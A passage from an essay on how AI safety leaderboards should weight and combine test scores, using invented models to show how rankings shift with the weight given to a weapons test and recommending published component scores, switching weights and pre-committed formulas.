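People who defend equal weights mostly argue that they make a leaderboard easier to trust, not that all harms are equally bad. Anyone can recompute a plain average, and an organiser who commits to one gives up an easy way to choose the winner. In the table of invented models, an organiser who could set the weapons weight anywhere from 25 to 35 percent could put T, V or U first and give a plausible reason for each choice.

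Critics of equal weights answer that they are also a judgement about severity, and a strange one, because they count a point on an insults test the same as a point on a weapons test. High correlations between tests don't justify equal weights. Even if the weapons test usually agreed with the others, the few models on which it disagreed would be the ones that mattered. Equal weights don't prevent tuning either, since splitting the Risk Index's virology test in two moved Grok 4.3 into second place.

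The best reply is that severity weights have the same problem and add another, because an organiser can choose the weights as well as the tests. Severity estimates also come from people with interests. Artificial Analysis, whose safety index gives extra weight to refusals, chose harms that its industry partners identified as of most concern. It developed the accompanying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both build AI models. The partners may well be right about child safety and chemical weapons, but a developer whose model did badly would have some grounds for complaint.

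Written criteria would make severity ratings depend less on who gives them. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to rate jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The proposal follows the CVSS scale, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Such a scale could support the choice of weights within an area like cyber misuse, but it wouldn't settle how to weigh a dangerous jailbreak against a dishonest answer.

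The argument for weighting tests by severity supports more than a modest extra weight. Suppose a point on the weapons test is worth a hundred points on any other test, even after allowing for how rare weapons requests are. The matching weights are 97 percent for weapons and 1 percent for each of the other three tests. A panel that settles on 50 percent for weapons treats a point there as only three times as important as a point on insults, which is hard to defend on either side's reasoning.

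Setting a pass mark for the severe harm and then weighting the other tests equally comes closer to what both sides want. With a pass mark of 70 on weapons, T drops out, and V leads with an average of 78.3 on the remaining tests. Both steps are easy to check. The weakness is that the winner can depend on the pass mark. If it were 79, V would fail by one point and X would win. The organiser should therefore base the mark on an argument about acceptable risk and name any model whose score is within measurement error of it.

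### What a leaderboard should publish

It is most useful to publish every component score, unrounded, with its margin of error and any missing results marked. Without these, readers cannot try another way of combining the scores. A single score can also make a test look more biased than it is. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) looked for test questions on which OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal score had different chances of passing. Many questions seemed to favour one developer's models. Once standard, contextual and copyright questions were scored separately, only one or two still did, depending on the statistical check. Most of the apparent bias came from combining kinds of refusal on which the two companies' models differ.

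The formula should reproduce the published scores and show how missing tests count. The one on EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* page does not reproduce the published scores. Each weight also needs a reason stated as an exchange rate, such as "we would accept three more points of dishonesty to gain one point on weapons", because that gives readers something specific to dispute, unlike "weights reflect expert judgement".

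Next to the top places, the publisher should print the switching weights. For the invented models, with the three other tests sharing the remaining weight equally, the whole story fits in a small table:

| Model | Comes first when weapons count for | Places it can take if weapons count for 20 to 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| T | less than 28% | 1 to 4 |
| V | 28% to 35% | 1 to 2 |
| U | more than 35% | 1 to 4 |
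| X | never | 3 to 4 |

A list headed by T with 79.8 points omits all of this. The last column shows that V is the safest choice for a buyer who is unsure which weights to use, although it ranks second under equal weights.

Models should share a place when the evidence doesn't show which is better. Organisers can reasonably call two models tied if their gap is within sampling error, or if their order reverses within the range of weights the organisers consider defensible. They should state which reason applies. Ties don't always form neat groups, because A may be tied with B and B with C while A is clearly ahead of C. Reporting a range of places for each model, as in the table above, avoids having to decide where one group ends and the next begins.

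Finally, the organisers should fix the weights before they see the results. If a leaderboard is already running, they can do this only for models they haven't tested yet, so they should announce a new formula before the next models arrive and publish the ranking under both formulas for a while. Artificial Analysis (2026) does part of this for its Decision Index, which ranks models built for making decisions and isn't a safety index. In November 2026 it announced a second version, listing each new weight next to the old one. It cut three tests from 25 percent each to 15, 15 and 10 percent, removed a saturated test, and added a new private test at 30 percent. The top three models in the new version scored 73, 73 and 72. With leads that small, readers would also need the new models' scores under the old weights to know whether the change of formula determined which model came first.
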